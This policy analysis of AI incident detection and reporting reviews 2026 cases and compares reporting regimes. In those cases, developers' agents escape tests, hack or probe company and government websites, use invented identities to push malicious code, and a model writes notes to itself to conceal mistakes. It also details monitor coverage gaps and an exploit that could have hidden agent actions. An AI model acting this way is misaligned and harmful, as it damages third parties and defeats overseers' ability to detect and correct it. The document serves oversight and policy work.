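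On 25 September, OpenAI announced it had notified dozens of third parties about potentially harmful or unexpected activity by its models during training and testing. It sends these notices when models may have bypassed security controls or made an online service less available, or when their misaligned behaviour harmed a website in some other way. The cases ranged from the use of exposed login details to "agent spam", OpenAI's term for posts that change a site's content and may need cleaning up. OpenAI said some of the activity involved sites run by governments and public agencies, partly because it often directs models doing research to authoritative sources.

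MeriTalk cites reports in the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal that the affected sites included those of the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Departments of Education and Commerce. Commerce, which would have collected reports on training runs under the 2023 order, apparently heard from OpenAI this time as the owner of an affected website. Such a notice probably goes to whoever runs the site and covers only what happened there. OpenAI generally withholds the names of the organisations it notifies, though they are free to identify themselves. An agency that wanted to see the pattern across sites would have to find the other recipients or ask OpenAI for the list.

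### Slow detection or slow disclosure

These delays may have occurred because the companies were slow to find out what their models had done, or because they knew and were slow to tell anyone. The ranges below are wide because several dates are known only to the month.

| Incident | Event to company's discovery | Discovery to first notice to an authority | Discovery to publication |
|---|---|---|---|
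| Anthropic, earliest of the three found in July | 85–114 days | At most 6 days | 6 days |
| Anthropic, fourth incident | 182–242 days | Unknown | 9–39 days |
| Medicare portal (reported dates) | 32–91 days | 10–40 days | 31–91 days, counting to OpenAI's admission in October |
| German wiki | Unknown | Unknown, but the Commission had a report by 7 September | Weeks, according to employees |
| Unpublished incidents in California's count | Unknown | Unknown, but investigators had the total by 16 November | Only the total, on 16 November |

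Almost all of Anthropic's delay came from slow detection. It took months to notice the break-ins and then six days to publish the first three. These timings rely on Anthropic's own dates, which METR may be able to check. Neither of the two victims it reached had noticed the break-ins, so neither would have reported them.

OpenAI was sometimes slow to detect problems too. During training, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes to itself with instructions to conceal mistakes. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that a monitor covering 20 per cent of the samples caught this six weeks later. By contrast, California's complaint says that on 20 September OpenAI noticed within minutes that an agent had escaped from a training run and reached an outside chatbot, though the run continued for another two hours before staff stepped in.

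The wiki is the clearest case of slow disclosure, but not the only one. OpenAI acknowledged an intrusion into RubyGems, a repository of software packages, only after third parties had made it public, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehaviour, warns safety challenges remain*. On 16 September, OpenAI published six cases of behaviour it said it had observed in the previous six months, but the oldest dated from October 2025, at least 320 days earlier. Either OpenAI took about five months or more to notice the oldest case, or its description was imprecise.

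A company can have a good reason to delay disclosing an incident, since Anthropic's July account suggests that an early explanation may be wrong. But this is a much better reason to delay telling the public than to delay telling an authority, which can keep a provisional report confidential and expect corrections.

On this evidence, slow detection caused most of the delay in the cases with usable dates, while slow disclosure probably accounts for more of the incidents that outsiders never heard about. The second judgement is less certain because it relies on California's untested count. As Lemieux and Abouzeid note, the public record contains only incidents that someone observed and disclosed. A company that found a break-in and kept quiet would not appear in the table, so the table makes disclosure look better than it is.

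Late detection and slow disclosure call for different rules. A deadline that runs from discovery helps only with slow disclosure. Even if the law had required a report within 15 days of discovery, Anthropic would not have had to tell any authority about its January break-in before August. Detecting incidents sooner depends on a duty to monitor tests as they run. Finding old incidents depends on keeping records, and Anthropic could find the January break-in only because it still had the transcripts.

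In late May, a team at OpenAI noticed agents misbehaving in the internal software repository that other agents later used to coordinate the July attack. The team passed on a warning, but the company did not respond adequately. Whether OpenAI discovered the problem in May or in July depends on whether one team's knowledge counts as the company's. If it does, a deadline that runs from discovery would start about eight weeks earlier.

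## Information that does not come from the developer

Most of what authorities know about the incidents of 2026 came from the companies whose models were responsible, or from reviewers those companies let in, although Hugging Face detected the July intrusion on its own systems. Two records from that year do not rely on a developer's account. A non-profit lab found traces of the agents in public web records, and a British government institute caught agents misbehaving in its own tests. Governments could also learn from employees, auditors, cloud companies and people who study data centres from outside, but some of these sources have only been proposed.

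### Transluce's dataset

The website urlquery.net checks suspicious links for free. A user submits an address, the service opens the page in its own browser, and anyone can read the record unless the user has made it private. AI agents found that they could use the service to reach pages they could not open directly, and their use of it left public records.

Cable, Chiu and colleagues (2026), in *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net*, collected tens of thousands of these records for the research lab Transluce and published them as a dataset. They linked part of the traffic to OpenAI by comparing it with the activity of the German wiki agents, which OpenAI had already acknowledged were its own. Thousands of the requests went to many of the data sources the wiki agents also used, and this traffic fell sharply on the same day as the wiki activity.

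On three occasions in May and June 2026, agents that could not get data from a website began looking for security flaws in it. The targets were a digital library at the University of New Mexico, a service called Data USA that republishes American government statistics, and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. None of the hacking attempts appears to have succeeded, though the agents got the Australian file, which was public, from another of the institute's servers. OpenAI and Anthropic had traced their best-known break-ins to cybersecurity tests. The tasks in these three cases had nothing to do with hacking, so an official who asked only about such tests would have missed them.

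The dataset also moved back the date of the earliest known activity. The first clear case is from 6 March, when an agent looking for Thai drug-enforcement statistics tried one workaround after another as each failed. That is about two months before the RubyGems intrusion, which Transluce dates from 5 May. Weaker evidence goes back to November 2025, when the service received bursts of requests for theme-park and Thai government statistics, but Cable and colleagues are less confident that the same agents sent them. They write that the whole sequence is consistent with agents having learned the behaviour over one or more training runs, but does not prove it.

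They also warn that the records are incomplete. Help Net Security's *OpenAI agent hacking spree widens to Australia, targeting government website* (2026) reports that on 14 June, agents created a disposable email address and tried to register an account with the service, and that account holders can keep their scans private. Successful attempts could therefore be missing from the dataset.

A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added records from Arquivo.pt, a Portuguese web archive that fetches pages on request. On 17 June, agents had sent more than 200,000 requests through it to a US Department of Education website, including one crude, unsuccessful hacking attempt. The requests matched a question about school counsellors and racial harassment in four southern states, from a public Google benchmark. More than 10,000 of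 them carried a tag beginning "oai", which points to OpenAI, although anyone can add a tag to a web request. The researchers found a similar pattern at Library and Archives Canada, but did not confidently attribute it to OpenAI.

Transluce told the Department of Education about the attempt on 25 September, 100 days after it happened. A spokesperson said the department had seen no impact on its services. The department's own logs may not have helped much, because they would presumably have shown visits from a Portuguese archive rather than an AI company. The Australian government did not depend on Transluce in the same way, because OpenAI had reportedly already notified it. On the day the first Transluce report came out, the prime minister announced that OpenAI's agents had infiltrated several government websites. OpenAI acknowledged its involvement in a statement, some weeks before it gave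 its account to the parliamentary hearing.

Officials in any country could have read most of these records as soon as the agents created them, if they had known where to look. No one published the first clear case until 201 days after it occurred. Researchers seem to have started from the wiki. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) describes a German researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, who gave the published wiki data to his own AI agent and asked it to search for similar fingerprints elsewhere. Within hours of the first news report, he was sharing sites that the report had not mentioned.

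Public traces can also reveal agents whose developers have reported nothing to any authority. In one case listed in Transluce's *Incident Investigations*, Grok 4.5 and models from the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu tried to get around a website's restrictions during public benchmark runs. But in two other cases from October, the model and operator are unknown. An official with such a record knows that an agent did something but not which company to ask about it, and learns nothing about models that stay inside a company's network. This source may also disappear, because a developer can block its agents from using the services where they leave traces without stopping the behaviour that led them there.

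### The British tests

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities. In July 2026 it ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times on simulated networks, using seven models. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of those runs. All 19 actions took place on the live internet and were directed at real people or organisations. In the most serious sequence, an agent used invented identities to press a programmer to accept malicious code into a public project. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

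AISI's counts make it possible to calculate how often each model misbehaved:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% | 11–35% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% | 0.5–15% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0–8% |

Nobody can use a list of disclosed incidents to calculate the share of runs in which something went wrong, because the list includes only the incidents that somebody noticed and the company chose to disclose. If a company reports four break-ins one year and eight the next, its models may have become more dangerous, but it may also have run twice as many tests, installed better monitors or become more willing to publish. AISI reviewed the full set of runs, including the 112 in which it found nothing. Officials could repeat the same challenge with next year's models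 and see whether the share had risen.

Of the cases they studied, Lemieux and Abouzeid found such a denominator only in the AISI report. Their reading is slightly strict, since Anthropic published the number of test runs it had searched. But those runs covered many different exercises, and the search missed a break-in, so a rate based on them would mean little.

The true uncertainty in the table's percentages is wider than the ranges show. The ranges were calculated as if each run were independent of the others, but one agent left behind public messages and accounts that later agents found and used. Most of the 19 actions also came from one sustained effort by a single agent. Even so, it would be surprising if Mythos 5 were no more prone to this behaviour than the five models with no cases.

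These rates were measured under unusual conditions, so they do not imply that one in five ordinary sessions with Mythos 5 would end in an attack on a stranger. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the task without exceeding its scope, though agents also misbehaved when the task was solvable as intended. AISI does not know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people.

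Because AISI ran the tests, it can also check what developers say about them. According to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents caught in new breaches when tested*, OpenAI wrote that both unapproved actions by its agents involved using the internet in ways the prompt had forbidden. AISI wrote that it had not specifically told the agent to avoid using its open internet access in this way. The two statements may concern different instructions or different runs. AISI can settle the question because it has the prompts, but a government with only OpenAI's statement could not.

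Governments that test models directly still depend on developers to supply them. Daily Sabah notes that AISI gets access under voluntary agreements, so a company could decline to supply its next model. AISI sees only what a model does in testing, not how the company uses it internally.

The behaviour began on 25 July, but AISI did not detect it until 28 July, when general security monitoring picked up unusual data leaving one of its systems. Staff then stopped every run within an hour. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the agents as they worked, but now plans to add it. The episode is mainly an argument for holding testers to the same standards as developers, since OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar mistakes in their own tests. It also supports a common objection to giving more outsiders access to powerful models, which is that each new tester is another place where something can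 go wrong.

### Employees

An employee can tell an official what a company knew and when, which no web record or government test can establish. In the case of the German wiki, this was the main unanswered question. Employees anonymously gave Reuters an answer but, as far as anyone knows, did not give one to a regulator.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has barred developers from retaliating against certain employees ("covered employees") who disclose information about catastrophic risks or violations of the act (National Law Review, *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks*, 2026). These employees can sue the company and ask a court for a quick order to stop the retaliation. Their right to sue makes this protection stronger than the rest of the act, which only the Attorney General can enforce. Developers must also tell covered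 employees about these rights, either through a permanent notice at work or in writing once a year.

SB 53 protects only employees who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A safety researcher would qualify, but a contractor, or an engineer who came across the same evidence while fixing a server, might not. The disclosure must also concern a violation of the act or a catastrophic risk. Almost none of the incidents of 2026 clearly met the act's definition of a critical safety incident, so a company that kept quiet about one of them may not have violated the law, and an employee who reported it would then have to argue that it revealed a catastrophic risk. California's general whistleblower law protects employees in any job, but it also requires a suspected violation of some law.

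The European AI Office's whistleblower tool accepts reports from a wider group, including contractors and anyone else with a professional connection to a provider. According to Help Net Security, the office can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without learning the person's name. The employer may still be able to identify someone on a small team from the details of the report. Anonymity is probably the main protection for an engineer in San Francisco, since European rules against retaliation would be hard to enforce against an American employer.

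The AI Office has two other channels, and neither is anonymous. One takes complaints from individuals and organisations but excludes the duties of general-purpose model providers, so it would not cover a complaint that OpenAI had failed to disclose an incident. The other lets businesses that build products on somebody else's model complain that the provider has broken its duties, including those on incident reporting. However, a business that depends on the provider has a reason to stay on good terms with it.

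American federal law already protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to an official in order to report a suspected crime or other violation. This makes trade secrecy a weak objection for companies to raise against employees' confidential reports to a government. A more serious problem is that one employee sees only part of a company. An engineer may report a frightening transcript without knowing that a colleague has already fixed the cause. Whistleblowers are therefore most useful to an authority that can follow up with a formal demand for documents. The AI Office can make such a demand, but SB 53 does not give Cal OES that power.

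### Auditors

An auditor can read the internal records that a company only summarises for officials. In California, for example, an auditor could compare a developer's confidential summary of the risks of internal use with the full assessment, or check whether staff ran the tests that the company committed to in its framework. Auditors usually work from past records and samples, so they are better at finding weak processes than at warning that an AI agent is currently outside the developer's control.

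An Illinois law, SB 315, requires independent audits, but only from 2028. Until then, officials can't rely on those audits for information about the models companies are training now.

Two California proposals deal with who would do such work. SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state approve private organisations to certify developers' safety practices, and would have given certified developers a defence in lawsuits over harm. That defence could have encouraged developers to take part, but it would also have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. AB 1405 would require AI auditors to enrol with the state and would give people a way to report auditors' misconduct. The two appear to be the bills on safety assessments and auditor standards that OpenAI backed in September 2026. Neither was in force that autumn.

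That is one form of the best-known objection to audits, that the company being audited pays the auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied this problem in Gujarat, India, where factories hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just below the legal limit. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other staff recheck some of the readings. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

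A state could easily copy this arrangement for AI, since so few companies would have to pay into the fund. Random assignment would be harder because there are few auditors. One of them, METR, has reviewed OpenAI's July incident, is investigating four incidents at Anthropic and is expected to review AISI's. Judging whether a safety test was any good also takes more expertise than rechecking a smoke reading.

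Developers also worry that audits threaten secrecy and security, and they have more reason to worry about auditors than about whistleblowers. An auditor may work for several competitors in turn, and each additional person with access to a model's weights creates another opportunity for theft. But most audit questions concern test records, monitoring logs and decisions, which an auditor can examine on the company's premises without access to the weights. METR worked at OpenAI in roughly this way. The drawback is that officials then receive the auditor's conclusions but little of the evidence, and under arrangements such as the White House accord they do not receive the conclusions either.

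### Cloud providers

Many developers rent at least some of their chips. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that the companies renting them out could act as intermediaries between developers and governments by verifying who their largest customers are, keeping records of heavy use and reporting training runs above a threshold. Banks similarly check customers' identities and report large or suspicious payments.

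A cloud company's billing records are enough for a rough calculation. Suppose a customer rents 20,000 H100 chips for 90 days. Each is rated at about 10^15 operations a second, so the most they could perform at that speed is:

20,000 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10^26 operations

At a more typical 40 per cent of the rated speed, the total would be about 6 × 10^25. The bill therefore sets an upper limit on the customer's training compute. It does not show what the model can do, or whether the customer was training one model, training several or serving users. A cloud company might be able to tell some of these uses apart by patterns in network traffic and power use, but with less certainty.

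The customer could also rent half of the chips from each of two providers. Each provider would calculate an upper limit of about 8 × 10^25 operations, which is below a threshold of 10^26, so neither would have to report the customer's use. An authority could add the two figures together only if both providers reported use below the threshold and identified the customer reliably. Splitting one run between distant data centres slows it down, but the customer could do pre-training with one provider and reinforcement learning with the other.

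No American, European or Californian rule in force requires cloud companies to report large customers. A federal proposal would have required them to report foreign customers, but it depended on the executive order that Trump revoked. SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required operators of large computing clusters to collect information about customers who might train a covered model.

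Cloud companies could reasonably object that such rules would drive foreign customers to competitors elsewhere. Customers would worry about their trade secrets, although their provider already has the billing data and would share it only with the government. A more serious problem is the gap in coverage, because for some of the most important runs the cloud provider and the developer are the same company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, and xAI built its own cluster for Grok. Amazon and Microsoft are separate from Anthropic and OpenAI but have invested heavily in them, and might be reluctant to report anything embarrassing. Officials would probably learn most from cloud providers' reports about newcomers and foreign developers, whom they currently know least about.

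### Estimates of compute and data centres

Epoch AI estimates the training compute of hundreds of models without needing the developers' permission. When it can't calculate compute from the model's size and data, or from the chips and training time, it compares the model's test scores with those of models whose compute it knows. It grades each estimate by confidence. The true figure should usually be within a factor of about three of the estimate for the most confident grade, ten for the middle grade and thirty for the most speculative.

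These error ranges matter near a legal threshold such as 10^26 operations. If an estimate of 4 × 10^26 could be off by a factor of three, the true figure is between 1.3 × 10^26 and 1.2 × 10^27, so the model is above the threshold. With an estimate of 1.5 × 10^26, the range is 5 × 10^25 to 4.5 × 10^26. An official could not use that estimate to accuse the developer of failing to report, but could use it to justify asking the company for its own figure. Most such estimates also appear after release, whereas a notice under the EU AI Act can arrive before training has finished.

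Data centres are visible earlier, since a large one takes many months to build. Epoch AI studies satellite images, building permits and company announcements, and estimates a site's power capacity partly from its cooling equipment. Nearly all the electricity that chips use becomes heat, and the number and size of the rooftop fans indicate how much heat the building can remove. Similar fans can differ in capacity, so an estimate from cooling alone may be wrong by up to a factor of two.

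Estimating the size of a training run from a building's power use requires several further assumptions. An H100 chip needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, so a site drawing 140 megawatts could run about 100,000 of them. A run on a cluster of that size can fall on either side of the 10^26 threshold, as the earlier example of Grok 3's generation of chips showed. An estimate from power use is even less certain than one from a chip count, because power use does not show what share of the chips the owner used for the run, or whether they were newer chips that do more computation per watt.

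Power data might help a utility judge whether a data center is training a model or serving users. Thousands of chips in a training run pause and restart together, which makes the site's power use swing within seconds, while demand from users changes more gradually. But operators have begun to smooth out these swings to protect the grid, so a site with steady power use may still be training a model.

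This work needs no new law, and its methods are open enough for others to check. It also works where the other sources mostly don't, because a government can photograph a data centre in a rival country that has no reporting rules, refuses inspectors and punishes whistleblowers. The images could show roughly how much computing power that country will soon have, but not how the resulting models behave.

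## Where information is lost when developers report on themselves

Because outside sources reveal little about what happens inside a company's network, officials still depend mostly on self-reporting, in which the regulated company detects, classifies and reports its own events. An incident has to pass through five steps before it tells a government anything:

1. It occurs.
2. The developer detects it.
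3. The developer judges it reportable.
4. The developer files a report.
5. Officials understand the report.

### The share that reaches a government

The share of incidents that officials end up understanding is the product of four rates, one for each step after the first:

Share = detection × judgement × filing × understanding

Each rate is a share of only the incidents that got through the previous step. The filing rate, for instance, is the share of incidents the company considers reportable that it actually reports.

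In an example with invented rates, a developer detects 60 per cent of its incidents, judges 30 per cent of those reportable and files reports on 80 per cent of those, and officials understand 70 per cent of the reports. Officials therefore understand about 10 per cent of all incidents (0.6 × 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7). If the developer filed every report it thought was required, that share would rise only to about 13 per cent, but if it judged twice as many incidents reportable, the share would double to about 20 per cent. The lowest rate leaves the most room for improvement, so widening the definition of a reportable incident might achieve more than a campaign against companies that illegally withhold reports.

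The formula treats all incidents alike, which is a serious limitation. A company that reports the ten worst incidents out of 100 gets the same score as one that reports the ten most trivial.

Nobody knows the real rates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, recommend that analysts give no figure when its plausible range spans more than two orders of magnitude, and the share of frontier incidents that reach a government may well be such a case. They also prefer trends to totals, because a bias that stays the same from year to year distorts a trend less. But the detection rate probably changed in 2026, because developers expanded their monitoring considerably, so officials should expect more reports in 2027 even if nothing gets worse.

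The incidents of 2026 lost information at different steps:

| Incident | Detection | Judgement | Filing | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Nine days after the attack began | Doubtful under both EU and Californian law | OpenAI told the Commission before going public | First accounts got the agents' motive wrong |
| Anthropic's January break-in | Six to eight months | Unknown | Unknown | METR's investigation still to come |
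| Medicare portal (reported dates) | One to three months | No EU or Californian duty to tell Australia | OpenAI told Australia in September | Unknown |
| German wiki | Unknown | OpenAI treated it as a research matter | The Commission had a report by 7 September | Contents not public |

### Detection

OpenAI missed several chances to detect the Hugging Face attack earlier. According to OpenAI's August account, an agent left its first note for other agents in the company's software repository on 12 May, and another reached the internet through the repository on 26 May. On 4 July, heavy traffic from agents crashed the repository. Security staff opened an incident the next day, closed one of the flaws the agents had used and later rebuilt the system. The rebuild erased the agents' message board, which the leaders of the response did not know existed. Testing resumed, and the agents had a new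 board by 8 July.

On 19 July, an alert about suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems finally exposed the attack. The company learned what its agents had done to Hugging Face because they then attacked OpenAI too.

OpenAI already had monitors reading agents' written reasoning in many of its frontier training runs and most internal use of coding agents, but not in the tests that led to the attack. OpenAI later replayed the records through its expanded system and found that it would have raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. The replay may overstate how well the system would have worked, because by then OpenAI knew what kind of behaviour to look for.

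Coverage was also partial in some training runs. Lemieux and Abouzeid report that the monitor that caught GPT-5.6 Sol's notes about concealing mistakes covered 20 per cent of the samples in certain runs. If a monitor checks a random fifth of samples and always recognises a problem, it has a 20 per cent chance of catching something that happens once. If the problem occurs in ten samples, the chance of catching it at least once is 1 − 0.8^10, or 89 per cent. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find a model's habits but a poor way to find a single escape. A real monitor will also miss some problems in the samples it checks, so the 20 per cent figure is not a detection rate.

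OpenAI says it now monitors all frontier reinforcement learning runs and evaluations, along with internal use of its Codex coding agents. METR tested the internal monitoring system in a pilot exercise in October 2026. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI’s internal monitoring system* reports METR's estimate that the system could check between 75 and 94 per cent of the traffic from OpenAI's internal agents, counting only those that ran on GPT-5.5 or a stronger model. METR also found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their recent actions, and two settings that could switch off monitoring for new agents. OpenAI said it had patched all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but METR had not evaluated that claim.

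### Deciding what counts

The law may excuse a company from reporting an event it has detected, before anyone judges whether the event should be reported. The EU's definition of a reportable incident covers only harm that has already happened, and SB 53's definition is mostly limited to such harm. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* notes that neither law defines "incident" in general, only the narrower kind that companies must report.

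Suppose a company detects 100 escapes by its agents. The legal definition of a reportable incident clearly covers five of them and may cover another five. The company decides that the doubtful cases don't qualify, so it reports five. Officials cannot tell from these reports that the definition excluded 90 cases and the company excluded another five. They could find out if the company had to keep a list of the events it decided not to report and show it to them on request. California seems to have obtained something similar from OpenAI by subpoena, when it learned of more than 80 losses of control, compared with the 27 the company had made public.

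Lawmakers may have had incidents with deployed models in mind. The principles that Bommasani and colleagues drew up for California describe incident reporting as a way to monitor the effects of AI after deployment, but the best-known incidents of 2026 happened while companies were training or testing their models.

OpenAI has since tightened its internal rules. For the most severe alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Its description of this procedure does not mention telling a government.

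### The economics of reporting oneself

A company that believes it has a reportable incident still has to decide whether to report it. The standard economic analysis, *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994), examines why anyone would report their own harmful acts and what society gains when they do.

In their model, an authority examines people at random, with probability p, and anyone it finds to have caused harm pays a penalty s. The authority then offers a smaller penalty r to people who come forward. A person who cares only about the average cost will come forward if:

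r ≤ p × s

For example, if the chance of examination is 10 per cent and the penalty is $50,000, the expected penalty for keeping quiet is $5,000. If the authority charges $5,000 for a confession, everyone who has caused harm will confess. Nobody has a new reason to cause harm, because the expected cost of doing so is still $5,000. The authority also no longer needs to examine those who confessed. If 200 out of 1,000 firms caused a spill, it examines a tenth of the other 800 instead of a tenth of all 1,000, which saves 20 examinations. Firms that dislike risk gain too, because they exchange a small chance of a large penalty for a known cost.

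The examinations cannot stop altogether. If p is zero, the right-hand side is zero, and nobody will pay anything to confess. Self-reporting makes inspection cheaper but cannot replace it. A government that relies on companies' reports because it has no other way to find incidents gives those companies less reason to report.

Kaplow and Shavell assume that people know what they have done, but an AI developer often doesn't, and it can choose how hard to look. If a law penalises developers for failing to report incidents they know about, but not for failing to look for them, they are safer not looking. Kolt and colleagues similarly warn that a duty to disclose the results of safety tests may deter some developers from testing rigorously. In the invented example, suppose a heavier penalty raises the filing rate from 80 to 100 per cent but makes the company monitor less, so that its detection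 rate falls from 60 to 45 per cent. The share reaching officials then falls from 10.1 to 9.5 per cent. A penalty for late reporting therefore works best alongside a duty to monitor.

### The two maximum fines

A company following this rule would then report if doing so costs less than the penalty for silence multiplied by the chance of being caught. A developer with an annual turnover of $20 billion faces a maximum fine of $1 million per violation under SB 53 and $600 million, or 3 per cent of turnover, under the AI Act.

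| Chance of being caught | Expected fine under SB 53 | Expected fine under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10,000 | $6 million |
| 10% | $100,000 | $60 million |
| 50% | $500,000 | $300 million |
| 100% | $1 million | $600 million |

If a report would cost this company $5 million in legal fees, staff time and lost business, paying SB 53's fine would be cheaper than filing, even if the state were certain to find out. Under the AI Act, the expected fine would exceed the cost of filing if the chance of being caught were above about 0.8 per cent.

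These figures are upper limits, because regulators seldom impose the maximum and the company might persuade a court that it never had to report. If there is an even chance that the law covers an incident, every figure in the table halves. Vague definitions therefore weaken the financial incentive to report, as well as confusing companies that want to comply. Several violations in one incident would increase the Californian figure, but matching the European one would take hundreds.

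A fine also requires a legal duty to report, which most countries don't impose. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) examined 105 records on serious incident reporting, 78 of which recorded the absence of a rule. Only two of Australia's 45 provisions on AI governance dealt with incident reporting.

### Why companies report anyway

Fear of a fine does not explain why OpenAI told the European Commission about the Hugging Face attack in July 2026, because the Commission did not yet have the power to fine it. Nor does it explain why OpenAI also reported the German wiki, which probably did not meet the legal definition.

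Reputation probably explains more. Admitting to an incident damages a company's reputation, but being caught hiding one usually damages it much more. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an admission would cost $20 million in lost business and an exposed cover-up $200 million. With SB 53's $1 million fine added, silence has an expected cost of p × $201 million, where p is the chance of exposure. Reporting therefore costs less if p is above about 10 per cent. The fine is less than half a per cent of the $201 million.

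In this example, whether the company discloses depends almost entirely on whether it expects somebody to find out. Hugging Face had already announced that an AI agent had attacked it, so OpenAI could hardly expect its own role to stay secret. In other cases, public web records, employees and government tests give officials information directly. They also make it riskier for companies to withhold information, because they raise the chance of exposure.

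By the same reasoning, companies are likely to disclose least about incidents that never leave their own networks. The gap between OpenAI's two counts fits this prediction, although no court has tested California's figures. Anthropic's behaviour in July fits less well, because it published break-ins that the victims it reached had not noticed. It may have expected closer scrutiny after OpenAI's announcement, wanted a reputation for candour, or thought that the victims ought to know.

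Companies also report because they want to influence the rules. OpenAI had already disclosed a serious incident when it asked California to extend SB 53 and Congress to adopt clear reporting rules, so its requests were more likely to be taken seriously. A company with that motive will prefer to disclose incidents that support the rules it wants.

If only officials read the report, admitting an incident might cost a company $2 million instead of $20 million, and it would do better financially to report when the chance of exposure is above about 1 per cent. That is a good argument for exempting incident reports from public records laws.

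### The comparison with aviation

People who want companies to report near misses often point to aviation. On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly crashed on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

In 1976 the United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System to pass on such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send confidential reports to the space agency NASA, which removes the names before anyone else can use the reports. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) pays for the system but does not run it, because pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences.

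The system also offers limited immunity. If the FAA learns of a violation from another source, it will not fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the pilot reported the event within ten days. The violation must have been inadvertent and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence, and the pilot must have had no violation in the previous five years. In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the FAA sets r at zero for violations that meet these conditions and keeps s for the rest.

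European aviation law combines voluntary reports with mandatory ones. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) describes a 2014 regulation that requires authorities to remove identifying details and protects people who report honest mistakes. The paper suggests a similar approach for incident reports under the AI Act. It contrasts aviation with the Biological Weapons Convention, where fears of exposing intellectual property led to under-reporting.

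Aviation's main lesson applies directly to AI. OpenAI's agents used the company's package repository to get online, and a warning in May would have helped another developer with a similar repository. But a confidential reporting system would work differently with only a handful of developers.

Incident reports about frontier AI would be hard to keep anonymous. NASA can describe an aviation event in some detail without revealing who was involved, because thousands of pilots fly the same type of aircraft on the same routes. If a report said that an unreleased model had escaped from a cybersecurity test by exploiting a package repository, people in the industry could probably identify the company quickly. *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns that rare combinations of categories can identify whoever was involved, while broad categories hide the differences that make reports useful.

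Immunity matters less to a company than to a pilot, whose living may depend on a licence. A developer that avoided SB 53's fine by reporting an incident would save at most $1 million, and could still face lawsuits from victims and the state. Aviation's five-year condition would also exclude a developer whose agents escaped several times a year. A government could offer broader protection, but then a careless company could avoid responsibility by reporting. One compromise would be to bar the report from use in court while letting victims prove their case with other evidence.

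Aviation also suffers from reporting fatigue. People who file many reports and see nothing change may stop filing or write less, and officials who receive too many reports skim them. NASA receives about 100,000 reports a year and processes only some of them in full. AI has far fewer companies than aviation, but AI agents can generate events much faster than pilots can. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for break-ins. If one in 100,000 had contained a reportable near miss, it would have had to file about 4,800 reports. AI agents could write the reports and officials could use other agents to read them, but a serious case might still go unnoticed. It would be better to collect minor events in a quarterly count and require individual reports only for events that could have caused serious harm.

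In aviation, a pilot who sees an incident can report it without asking the airline. The closest equivalent at an AI developer is an individual engineer. The OpenAI team that noticed misbehaving agents in May passed its warning up through the company, but the warning did not reach the people running the response in July. An engineer might use a confidential channel to an independent body even if nobody had broken the law, and that body could warn other developers.

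### The "Responsible Reporting" proposal

Kolt and colleagues designed a reporting scheme for AI in 2024. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, one of the companies that would have had to report. They divide the information into three categories:

- **Development and deployment.** Developers would tell governments about current and upcoming training runs, including the model's architecture, data, compute and training objectives.
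- **Risks and harms.** This covers safety test results, evidence of dangerous capabilities, incidents and near misses. Other developers and independent experts would receive it as well as governments.
- **Mitigations.** Developers would describe their safeguards, and any cases where the safeguards had failed or staff had not used them, to the same wider group.

Only developers that contributed information would receive it from others. A report on a dangerous incident would describe what happened but leave out how the developer had trained the model, so rivals could learn from the failure without learning trade secrets. Developers might also pay a deposit and get it back in instalments as long as they took part in good faith. Reports could hide the developer's name from other developers but show it to governments that could keep the reports secure. Kolt and colleagues concede that recipients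 might still guess the developer's identity from the tests it had run.

They hoped that developers would begin voluntarily and that governments would then write parts of the scheme into law. For the second stage, they suggested protection from liability for companies that reported, penalties for false or negligent reports, and money for governments to hire people who could understand the reports.

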